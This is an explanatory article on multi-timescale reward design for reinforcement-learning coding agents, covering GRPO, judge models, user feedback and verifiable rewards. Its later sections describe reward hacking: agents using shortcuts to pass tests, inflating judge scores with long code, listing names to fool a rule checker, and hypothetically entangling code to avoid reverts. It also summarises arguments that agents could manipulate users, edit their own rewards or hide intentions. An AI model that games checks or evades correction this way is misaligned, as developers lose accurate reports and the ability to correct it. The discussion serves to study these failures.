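# Designing rewards at several timescales for AI agents on long tasks

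## Rewards, timescales and verification

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making the actions behind high scores more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of language models now use this method to train agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools (reading files, running commands, searching the web) and see the result of each call before choosing the next. On a long task, the designer can reward the agent for a single step, for reaching a milestone, for finishing, or for effects that appear months after it has stopped. Multi-timescale reward design is the problem of choosing these rewards and making them work together.

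The running example is a coding agent that receives a code repository and an instruction to add a feature, such as a button that exports a user's data as a spreadsheet. The agent has 100 tool calls to complete the task. At the end, a test suite hidden from the agent checks whether the export works. The software's owners also care about things no test suite can measure that day, such as whether their programmers can still maintain the code in a year.

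### How a reward trains an agent

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines an episode as a complete attempt at a task, from a fixed starting state to success, failure or time-out. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the instruction, its own earlier actions and the tool outputs so far, then draws one. Training changes the model's weights, which changes these probabilities.

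Researchers disagree on what counts as one action. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action, while *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) treats a whole response, including its reasoning and tool call, as one action. The larger unit is more convenient for designing rewards, so here a step of the coding agent means one tool call plus the text that leads up to it.

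The return at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink the later ones. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, give the usual formula, which written out is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … up to the last step.

Suppose the coding agent earns a reward of 1 at call 100 and nothing before. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first call is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. With γ = 0.95, it is about 0.006, so the result has almost no effect on the returns for early calls. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoid this by setting γ to 1, which gives every step of a successful episode the same return, including wasted steps. Discounting does not identify the useful steps either. As Huo and colleagues point out, it weights a step by its distance from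 the reward, not by what the step contributed.

A return provides little information without something to compare it with. A full score provides no new information if the agent always solves the task, but it is useful for learning if the agent nearly always fails. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the agent's expected return, from the actual return. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

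The baseline can come from a critic, a second network that uses the episode so far to predict the return. Yang and colleagues use one because they sample only one attempt per task in each training step. A critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is often about as large as the policy, and Wang and colleagues add that accurate value estimates are hard to learn when responses are long. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic.

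### One GRPO update, worked through

Let the coding agent attempt the export task eight times, the group size that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used for agents that plan trips. Two attempts pass the hidden suite and earn 1. Six fail and earn 0. The advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

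The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on. Within one group, changing the divisor only rescales every advantage by the same factor.

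The training program now assigns each attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it, then adjusts the weights to make tokens from the two successes more likely and tokens from the six failures less likely. A clipping rule limits the change to each token, based on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With a limit of 0.2, the rule stops rewarding further increases once this ratio passes 1.2. The original version also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, but Wu and colleagues removed this penalty to encourage exploration. The agent then makes eight attempts at another task, and the cycle repeats.

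This example shows two weaknesses. The first is that every call in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If a successful attempt spent thirty calls re-reading the same file, those calls also received +1.73. If a failed attempt found the right module and wrote nearly correct code with a single bug, all of that work received −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. The second weakness appears when all eight attempts fail. The mean and every difference from it are then 0, so the agent learns nothing about which attempt was better. If an agent solves the task once in a hundred tries on average, all eight attempts will fail about 92 per cent of the time.

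### Timing, grading and checking

A designer might get a training signal from groups in which every attempt fails by rewarding the number of tests passed. Suppose the hidden suite holds 20 tests and eight failing attempts pass 12, 9, 9, 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0 of them. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 3.97, so the best attempt gets +1.51, the next two +0.76, the middle three 0 and the worst two −1.51. These differences give the agent something to learn from, but the reward still comes only at the end of an attempt, and every token in the attempt still shares it.

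Much of the literature uses the word "dense" both for rewards that are graded more finely and for rewards that are given earlier. Yang and colleagues, at Tencent, trained a model to work in a computer terminal over episodes that could run to 300 tool calls or more. Their "dense process reward" is the number of assertions (single checks in a test program) that pass at the end, divided by 20 and placed on the last token. They write that density here concerns "value resolution rather than its temporal placement". Wu and colleagues compare a "dense" reward, which adds up partial scores for the constraints that a travel plan meets, with a "sparse" one, which is given only if the plan meets them all. Both rewards are based on the finished plan. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 62.8 per cent of test tasks with the dense reward and 60.9 per cent with the sparse one, but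 the order reversed at 1.5 billion parameters (33.1 against 33.8 per cent). These results compare ways of grading and don't show whether giving rewards earlier helps.

A reward's timing here means the step to which the designer assigns it, since the weight update comes after the episode in any case. The distinction between outcome and process rewards does not determine that step. In the *Plug-and-Play Verifier* paper, the outcome reward scores the final answer, and is zero if the agent submits no valid one, while the process reward combines verification scores for intermediate pieces of work. Under that definition, a designer could still add the process scores together and give the sum as one reward at the end.

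The remaining property is how anyone knows that the agent has earned the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts the sources of reward into models trained on preference data, rules or programs, and language models acting as judges. A reward is verifiable if it comes from a rule or program that checks a fact. The other sources supply a judgement, which is a proxy for a quality that no program can measure directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise calls the reward signal in training on human preferences a proxy objective at best. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic, because its developers had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. Its reward for those tasks was the plain sum of a rule-based check on the answer and a rule-based check on the format.

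Timing, grading and checking vary independently, as four possible rewards for the coding agent show.

| Reward | When the agent receives it | How finely graded | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool call is well formed | At every step | Pass or fail | By program |
| The hidden test suite | Once, at the end | Pass or fail, or a count of tests | By program |
| A judge model's score for the step | At every step | Partial credit | By judgement (proxy) |
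| The maintainers' review after a year | Once, long after the end | Partial credit | By judgement (proxy) |

Real systems use frequent rewards like those in the table. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes penalties for badly formed tool calls within episodes that can contain thousands of actions. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks whether each action is good by comparing it with the moves a reliable solver would allow, so the method works only on tasks that have such a solver. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scores progress during the task. With these scores, training reached a given success rate in fewer steps than with the sparse reward alone.

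A reward can be verifiable and still be far from the task's goal. If the goal is to let users export their data, a program can prove that call 37 was well formed, but that is almost no evidence that the export works.

### The designer's trade-off

The hidden suite is the same-day reward closest to what the owners want. The review after a year is closer still, but it comes far too late and too rarely to train on directly. Models learn slowly from rare rewards, as Clay and colleagues show. They trained a model on one competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved in 3.9 per cent of samples. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, while training with partial credit, which a judge model awarded for five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2 per cent. This case is idealised because the researchers built the reward around the known solution to a single problem,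 which nobody can do for every task in a training set.

The terminal agent's results suggest the same conclusion, but the comparison has more confounds. Yang and colleagues' first campaign used a pass-or-fail reward and raised the share of benchmark tasks solved from 43.8 to 47.2 per cent, never reaching the 49.4 per cent they had obtained by imitation training alone. Their final run, which used the test count as the reward, reached 64.0 per cent. That run also started from the better model, used different training tasks and had a critic trained in advance, so the change in reward explains only an unknown part of the gap.

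Models learn faster from frequent or finely graded rewards because these rewards are given for an easier goal, which is therefore different from the intended one. For example, Clay and colleagues trained a copy of their model away from the correct answer until it never gave that answer, then trained it with the partial-credit reward. The average reward rose to about 0.6, while the share of problems solved stayed at zero.

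The same team ran a simpler task, in which the model had to produce a particular film quotation. A small model initially succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10 per cent, while a reward for closeness, measured by the number of edits between the output and the quotation, raised it to nearly 50 per cent. When the model was already good at reproducing the quotation, the closeness reward led to fewer exact matches than the pass-or-fail reward, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as an exact match.

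Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets high reward in a way that the designer did not want. Formal definitions of a hackable reward compare how the reward and the true goal rank different policies. In the quotation task, a model received the pass-or-fail reward whenever the quotation appeared anywhere in its output. It could improve its chances by rambling, so the researchers added a length penalty to prevent this. A frequent reward can also lead an agent away from the designer's goal in milder ways that don't count as hacking.

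Designers of recommender systems have faced this problem for longer. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a video platform that records clicks all day and subscription renewals once a month. The platform's goal is renewals, but they are too infrequent to learn a policy from scratch. Clicks are plentiful, but a policy that maximises them perfectly can still do much worse on renewals than the best policy would. Clicks can still reduce how much renewal data is needed. In a numerical illustration with 50 parameters, where short-term data could determine 49 of them, starting from the short-term solution cut the need for long-term data by about 98 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues constructed that example to suit the point, and it doesn't count the short-term data required. Still, it is a fair picture of what a designer hopes to do: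 train mostly on frequent rewards and let the rare one decide the final policy.

### Several lines of research, no single method

There is no established method called multi-timescale reward design. *FinPos* (2025), a paper on a trading agent, uses the phrase for a reward that adds up price changes over 1, 7 and 30 days. Huo and colleagues use "multiple timescales" to describe adjusting the credit that each step gets from the final result, based on the environment's immediate response and the pattern of recent responses. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the timescales are discount factors, each with its own critic.

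*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reviews three older ideas that are also relevant: potential-based shaping, which rewards measured progress towards the goal; hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits the task into subtasks with their own rewards; and auxiliary rewards, which add the designer's hints to the main objective. Anyone who adds such rewards together under GRPO must also decide how to normalise them.

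A designer can borrow from all of this work, but some of it may not carry over. The trading agent's reward covers 30 days, yet a training program can calculate it immediately from recorded prices. There is no such record for the coding agent's review after a year, so that reward can't be calculated early.

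## Choosing what to reward at each timescale

The coding agent, its export task and the numbers in this example are invented. The designer has a hidden suite of 20 assertions and is considering five rewards. The agent could earn reward for each valid tool call, for each assertion the first time it passes, for passing all 20 at the end, for a high maintainability score from a reviewer model, or for a change that the owners haven't reverted (undone) 30 days after adding it to their software.

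| Reward | What it measures | What it misses | When the result is known | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each valid call | The agent can operate its tools | Whether the call was useful | At once | Almost nothing |
| Each of 20 hidden assertions, once | Which parts of the export work | Anything no assertion covers; parts that break again later | After each test run | Writing the assertions; many test runs |
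| All 20 assertions | Every tested part works at the same time | Anything no assertion covers; how close a failed attempt came | At the end | Writing the assertions; one test run |
| Reviewer model's score | A model's opinion of how easy the code will be to change | Whether anyone can in fact change it | At the end | Model calls, plus human ratings to check the model against |
| No revert within 30 days | The owners kept the change | Bad code that nobody has noticed yet | After 30 days | A real release and a month's wait |

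The assertions are much better evidence about the export than valid calls, which an agent can make by opening the same file 100 times. But the assertions leave gaps. One might check the export button and another the date filter, while none checks that a filtered list exports correctly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies such gaps by giving agents visible tests that check each feature on its own, then using held-out tests that combine the features as a real user would. Older features need checks as well. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, most steps re-test behaviour from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't break its previous work and still pass.

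Running the tests can take a lot of computing time, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes it as an important efficiency bottleneck in training agents. Suppose the suite takes two minutes and the agent edits files 30 times in each attempt. To reward each assertion as soon as it passes, the training program has to run the suite after every edit. For a group of eight attempts, that takes 480 minutes of computing, compared with 16 minutes if the suite runs only at the end of each attempt.

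The 30-day reward is more awkward to use because GRPO compares eight attempts at the same task, but the owners can add only one version of the export to their software. The other seven will never have a 30-day result. If the owners revert one change in twenty, they will also need about twenty changes to see one failure. By then, the agent that wrote the first change may be several versions out of date.

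### From a goal to a set of rewards

The designer should write down the goal before asking what is easy to measure. For the export task, the goal might be that users can download their own data and nobody else's, the rest of the software still works, and a programmer who has never seen the code can add a second file format next year. Each of these could turn out to be false, so the designer can ask what evidence would show that.

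The next step is to list the evidence available for each statement at each timescale. Privacy has good evidence on the same day, because a test can log in as one user and request another's file. The project's existing tests cover much of the rest of the software, and error reports add more evidence over the following weeks. Evidence about next year's programmer is scarce. Valid tool calls aren't direct evidence for any of the three statements, which is a reason not to reward them unless the agent can't learn otherwise.

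The designer should use a program to check the evidence wherever a program can do so. A program can check part of maintainability by detecting copied functions or type errors, for example. It can also test maintainability more directly by running a second agent to add the second file format and then testing the result. *Multi-step SWE* relies on a similar idea, since an agent that writes tangled code has to work with it at the next step.

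The designer then needs a proxy only for what the test suite doesn't check, such as whether names are clear and the design fits the project's conventions. The reviewer model's instructions should cover these qualities, but not whether the export works. The suite already checks that, and a second, less reliable check would let the agent earn reward with code that only looks right.

A reviewer can also help where tests already exist. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that tests can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail, and propose reward models that score an attempt without running tests. If six of the eight export attempts pass all 20 assertions, a pass-or-fail reward gives a clear ten-line change the same score as a 400-line copy of existing code. The reviewer could rank those six without affecting which attempts count as passes.

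### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, proposes three criteria for a reward signal. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether it stays reliable on unusual inputs and as the agent gets better at exploiting it.

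The team argues that most existing signals meet only two of the three criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what was intended, while expert review is faithful and robust but can't scale. The team rates judge models as scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, though the faithfulness rating seems too high given its own results below. The 30-day reward in the export example isn't scalable. Its robustness is doubtful too, because an agent could make its change hard to revert by entangling it with other code.

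The paper then tries four ways of building a reward: tests for software repairs, a rubric-based judge for web pages, user feedback for everyday programming, and an evaluator agent for large projects. Each relies more on open-ended judgement than the one before.

Even tests need checking before they are used for training. The Qwen team built repair tasks automatically from GitHub changes and kept only tests that failed before the original change and passed after it. Such tests detect the change but may not match the instruction. Some instructions were only a few words long, and some tests required a spelling mistake from the original code. The team had a judge agent inspect each task. Compared with human annotations, the judge scored 90.8 out of 100 at recognising clear instructions and 81.2 at recognising tests that matched them, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Tasks that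 the agent never solved were much more likely to be bad, so a task with a zero success rate may be broken rather than hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two public benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

The team also penalised attempts in which the agent used suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original solution. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests with a shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The overall pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, and a designer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the penalty made the agent worse. The same monitor applied the penalty and measured the outcome, so any passing attempt that used a shortcut it couldn't detect was counted as clean.

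### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric breaks a broad judgement into specific questions. A rubric for the maintainability of the export code might include "Does the code reuse the project's file-writing function?" and "Could someone add a new format without editing the old one?" A judge model answers each question, and a program combines the answers into a score.

The Qwen team tested this on 671 web-page tasks, with pages from eight models. The checklists averaged 25.9 items, of which 37.7 per cent were about function and the rest about content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical matters. Two judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as humans did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, the judges agreed with the human verdict only 34 to 41 per cent of the time, though ties may explain some of the disagreement. The judge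 with the higher rank correlation agreed less often in these comparisons.

The lower figures matter more for choosing a training reward. A model's rank is based on an average over hundreds of tasks, which removes most of the noise, while GRPO compares a few attempts at one task. Training over many such groups can average out a judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias toward the wrong thing.

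Large projects are harder still, because a specification leaves most of the implementation open and no fixed test suite can cover every possible design. For these projects, the team used an evaluator agent that turned the specification into a checklist, examined and ran the code, and gave an overall score. To test the evaluator, the team collected up to four solutions to each of 104 tasks that had good test suites, then compared the evaluator's scores with the test results.

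Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. They also sometimes repaired the code before grading it, ran the project's existing tests instead of writing their own, or excused failures. Revising the instructions several times raised the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best of four solutions from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent. Random choice would give 25 per cent. A longer list of rules then lowered the share to 59.6 per cent. The rise from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent hardly changed the average test score lost through the evaluator's choices (0.086 before, 0.089 after, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the remaining mistakes were larger on average.

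It isn't clear whether a designer should use the share of checklist items passed or the judge's overall score. The paper argues for the overall score because it agrees better with the tests. This held for all four judge models compared under the final instructions, but under the first three versions of the instructions, the checklist agreed better. I would measure which one agrees better for each judge.

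How good a judge has to be depends on its use. A judge used only to discard bad solutions can wrongly reject some good ones, as long as it rarely accepts bad ones. A judge used for reinforcement learning has to rank solutions correctly, with enough spread between their scores. If a strict reviewer gives all eight export attempts 3 out of 10, each score may be right, but every advantage is zero.

The team used its evaluator only to select solutions for a smaller model to imitate. Training on about 9,100 examples chosen by the evaluator raised the model's score from 11.4 to 23.5, while training on a similar number chosen at random raised it to 21.6. Training on all 19,050 examples without the evaluator raised it to 24.8. The evaluator therefore chose data better than chance, but roughly doubling the data helped slightly more. The experiment doesn't show how well the evaluator would work as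 a reward that an agent is trying to maximise.

### Feedback from users

Users know what they wanted but rarely give scores, so the Qwen team looked for their opinions in 125,528 recorded sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A judge model read each user reply for signs of approval or rejection of the assistant's previous work. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection. Rephrasing the same request is a less direct one, and accepting the result and moving on to a new request can indicate approval. The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It separately recorded whether the user's complaint was fair.

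After the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. People complain when something goes wrong and otherwise carry on, so a designer who counts only praise will have very little data. The complaints were also specific enough to be useful. More than half were about errors in carrying out the work, and roughly a fifth were about misunderstood requests.

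The team trained the agent directly on the labelled sessions rather than training a reward model on these replies, because it expected the agent to exploit the difference between such a model and what users wanted. The method made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model, and treated neutral stretches as ordinary examples to imitate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the agent solved 59.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.2 per cent after plain imitation of the same sessions. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1 and 14.8 per cent.

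Rejected work was worth keeping, since a session that ends in a complaint can still contain many sensible steps. When the team used a simpler method that only changed how strongly the agent imitated each stretch of work, removing the rejected stretches reduced the agent's average score from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent.

These replies come within minutes, so they cover what a user notices during the session. An engineer who accepts the export feature and moves on gives evidence that it appeared to work, but may later discover that nobody can change it.

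### Results that arrive later

One way to handle a long delay is to simulate what happens next, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Someone who rates a shopping assistant's advice immediately has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant can raise the rating by making the product sound better than it is. In RLHS, a language model first simulates the consequences, such as the customer buying the product and finding that it lacks a feature they needed, and the rating comes afterwards. Training on immediate ratings could make users more satisfied with advice that served them worse, and collecting ratings after the simulated outcome reduced this problem. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained with hindsight was also better at helping people reach their goals.

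This approach suits code well because some future changes to the code can be tried now. The second agent, which adds another file format, simulates a programmer working on the code next year. The simulation is limited because the designer has to guess which changes the owners will want, and an AI agent may cope easily with code that a person finds unreadable.

The other response is to use the real results but learn less from them. Rastogi and colleagues do this for recommender systems, with policies at two or more levels. The lower level uses plentiful short-term feedback to train a family of policies, each of which combines clicks, likes and purchases differently or applies a different adjustment to the rankings. The upper level uses the scarce long-term feedback only to learn which of these policies suits which user. In a system with three levels, monthly renewals can determine how the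 system pursues weekly returns, and weekly returns can determine how it pursues clicks.

They tried this in three simulated settings. In one, a chatbot talked to characters such as a child or an expert for five turns. Responses that seemed acceptable individually could add up to a harmful conversation, and choosing the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness for each character gave better results over the whole conversation. In another, based on records from a video platform, the upper level chose which groups of videos to promote to each user. This kept the rate of return visits high but somewhat reduced clicks. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the long-term rewards in these simulations, so the experiments show that the method can find a long-term pattern when there is one, but not how often real users follow one.

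The coding agent's designer could borrow this structure by training one policy that accepts a setting in its instructions, ranging from "make the smallest possible change" to "restructure where needed". The same-day rewards would depend on the setting. The designer would then use the owners' revert records only to choose a setting for each repository. With five settings, a few hundred results might be enough, because the designer would be choosing among five options instead of adjusting billions of weights.

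### Why proxies fail under pressure

A proxy that is accurate when the designer tests it can become misleading after training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which predates today's long-running agents. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true goal and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against the smaller models, its score from those models kept rising, but its score from the large model peaked and then fell.

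Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the true score was approximately

d(α − βd),

where α describes how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly it becomes misleading. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxy models did better, so a designer with a better judge can usually optimise for longer before the decline. The formulas don't transfer directly to the coding agent, whose designer has no true score to plot.

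Rubrics have the same problem. When the Qwen team trained a model on scores from judges given source code and screenshots, the model wrote increasingly long styling and script code, which raised its scores without a matching improvement in the pages. The team then had one model plan a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carry them out, and a judge grade the recording along with the code. Training with this judge gave higher test scores and kept the length of the code stable. Here the judge's evidence mattered more than the rubric's questions. A reviewer given only the text of the export code has the same weakness as the first judges.

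*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) explains reward hacking in terms of a reference policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind or collected data from. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy would have obtained, because the correlation held only for familiar behaviour.

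Rewarding an agent for code changes that survive 30 days could teach it to write worse code. Among changes written by ordinary programmers, those that survive a month are probably better on average than those that don't. But ordinary programmers hardly ever entangle a change with unrelated code to stop anyone from undoing it. An agent trained on this reward might, and its changes would then survive because of a flaw that makes them hard to undo.

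Laidlaw proposes maximising the proxy while penalising distance from the reference policy. He presents a theorem that the improvement in the proxy, minus a suitable penalty, is a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. He recommends instead the chi-squared divergence between how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. In five environments, this worked better than the usual penalty.

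Suppose, for example, that the reference policy entangles its changes in 0.1 per cent of attempts and the trained agent does so in 50 per cent. For this choice alone, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence about 249. If a harmless behaviour, such as adding a comment, rises from 30 to 50 per cent of attempts, the values are about 0.09 and 0.19. KL therefore penalises the shift towards the rare behaviour about 30 times as heavily as the harmless shift, and chi-squared penalises it about 1,300 times as heavily.

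The KL penalty also discourages good solutions that the reference policy almost never finds, which is why Wu and colleagues removed it from their travel planner. A designer can let the trained policy move further from the reference policy when a program checks the result, but should keep it closer when most of the reward comes from a judge.

### Steering measured signals with user feedback

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose grounded rewards, which come from the effects of actions in the world, such as exam results, error rates, energy use or profit. They object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies better than its raters can recognise. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who reports how a cake tasted is describing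 a consequence, while an expert who rates the recipe is prejudging it. Similarly, the reviewer model's score for the export code is a prejudgement, while a maintainer's complaint after trying to change the code is grounded.

No single signal of this kind covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton sketch one possible approach, a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then choose or combine the available signals. For a fitness goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would be used to adjust the network. The agent would optimise the measured signals at the lower level, while the upper level optimised the user feedback. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of learning.

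Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, rejects it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). His first objection is that a capable enough agent can game every signal on the list. If the reward is the step count from a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. User feedback doesn't solve this, because an agent can get better feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user. He also thinks the two-level design doesn't help, because if every available combination of signals leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, even a sophisticated method of choosing among them will select a dangerous one.

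He also argues that a perfect reward function wouldn't be enough. The agents he has in mind evaluate their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong about plans unlike anything in training. If an agent plans to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function, a correction after it has acted comes too late.

Silver had discussed a version of the first objection in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice that its actions were causing distress and change its combination of signals before the harm went far. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes responds that distress is another signal the agent could suppress at the source. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there.

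I think Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly about whether people can keep correcting the reward. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on users noticing problems and the system responding in time. Byrnes accepts that this works today, and calls it the usual debugging loop: developers train an agent, see what it does wrong and change the reward. He expects the loop to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and hide its intentions. The loop worked for the Qwen team's shortcut monitor, where reviewers kept finding new tricks and adding them to the list. In the public comments on *The Verification Horizon*, a reply that appears to come from one of its authors describes each hack as information about a part of the user's intent that nobody had managed to specify. Treating hacks this way is useful when people can see them.

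Byrnes agrees that rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but says it would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. For the export task, the possible reduction in danger is a reason not to put the 30-day result directly into the agent's reward. An agent trained only on what is true at call 100 has less to gain from influencing what the owners do next month. The designer can still use revert records to choose between settings or between versions of the agent. Choosing this way would still favour versions whose changes are hard to undo, but it involves a handful of choices that people can inspect, instead of thousands of automatic weight updates.

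## Judging how far a sparse, verifiable reward can be gamed

The coding agent's hidden suite gives at most one reward per attempt, and a program decides whether the agent earns it. Developers have tended to treat such rewards as the safe choice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* also used rule-based checks for reasoning tasks, because policies had exploited learned reward models.

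Since then, researchers have recorded many cases of models gaming program-based checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers and their errors. The claim that a sparse, verifiable reward is harder to game rests on four arguments. Some depend on how rarely the agent gets the reward and others on how the designer checks it, so some may apply to a given reward when others don't.

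### A single reward can't be farmed

Making rewards sparse can remove the incentive to create problems in order to fix them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward for cleaning up messes and so has a reason to make more of them. Similarly, a coding agent that earned a reward whenever a failing test started to pass could repeatedly break and repair the export button. If the agent is rewarded only for the state of the code at the end, the extra repairs earn it nothing.

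The cap on the total reward prevents farming here, and a designer can cap frequent rewards too. If each of the 20 assertions earns a reward only the first time it passes, the agent can't collect more than 20 rewards.

The cap also covers only one attempt, while training involves many thousands. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. An agent that finds such a program can collect the full reward on every later attempt at that task, and on other tasks where the same trick works.

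### A fixed program has no learned scoring errors

This argument depends on the reward being verifiable, not on its being sparse. A judge model learns its standards from examples, and an agent can find inputs on which those standards fail. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. A program that compares two numbers is unaffected by confident wording. It also applies the same rule throughout training, and a developer who finds a flaw in it can fix it permanently.

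Programs still contain their programmers' mistakes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the examples of a checker that runs only the tests the agent can see and one that accepts printed output as proof that the code works. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Such mistakes help an agent cheat only when the checker accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting a correct answer wastes a good attempt. Checkers for mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, at least 99 per cent of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86 to 93 per cent of the correct answers on average.

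Test suites for code more often make the opposite error, accepting wrong solutions, because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises a benchmark of real software changes by repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an attack on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks. In 23 of the 100, the attack found wrong solutions that passed the tests. It succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, which are done in a computer terminal. AI models decided which solutions were wrong, so these counts contain some error. DeepSeek's case for rule-based rewards is therefore stronger for mathematics than for code.

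A model can also game a checker that has no bug in the usual sense. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker tested only whether the submitted rule labelled the trains correctly. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

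The researchers detected this shortcut by checking each answer again on a copy of the task in which every train and car had a new name. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails. They ran both checks on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small model, passed the first check and failed the second on 368 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest. The much larger GPT-5 did so on 4. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, over nine-tenths of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. Some answers were lists in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

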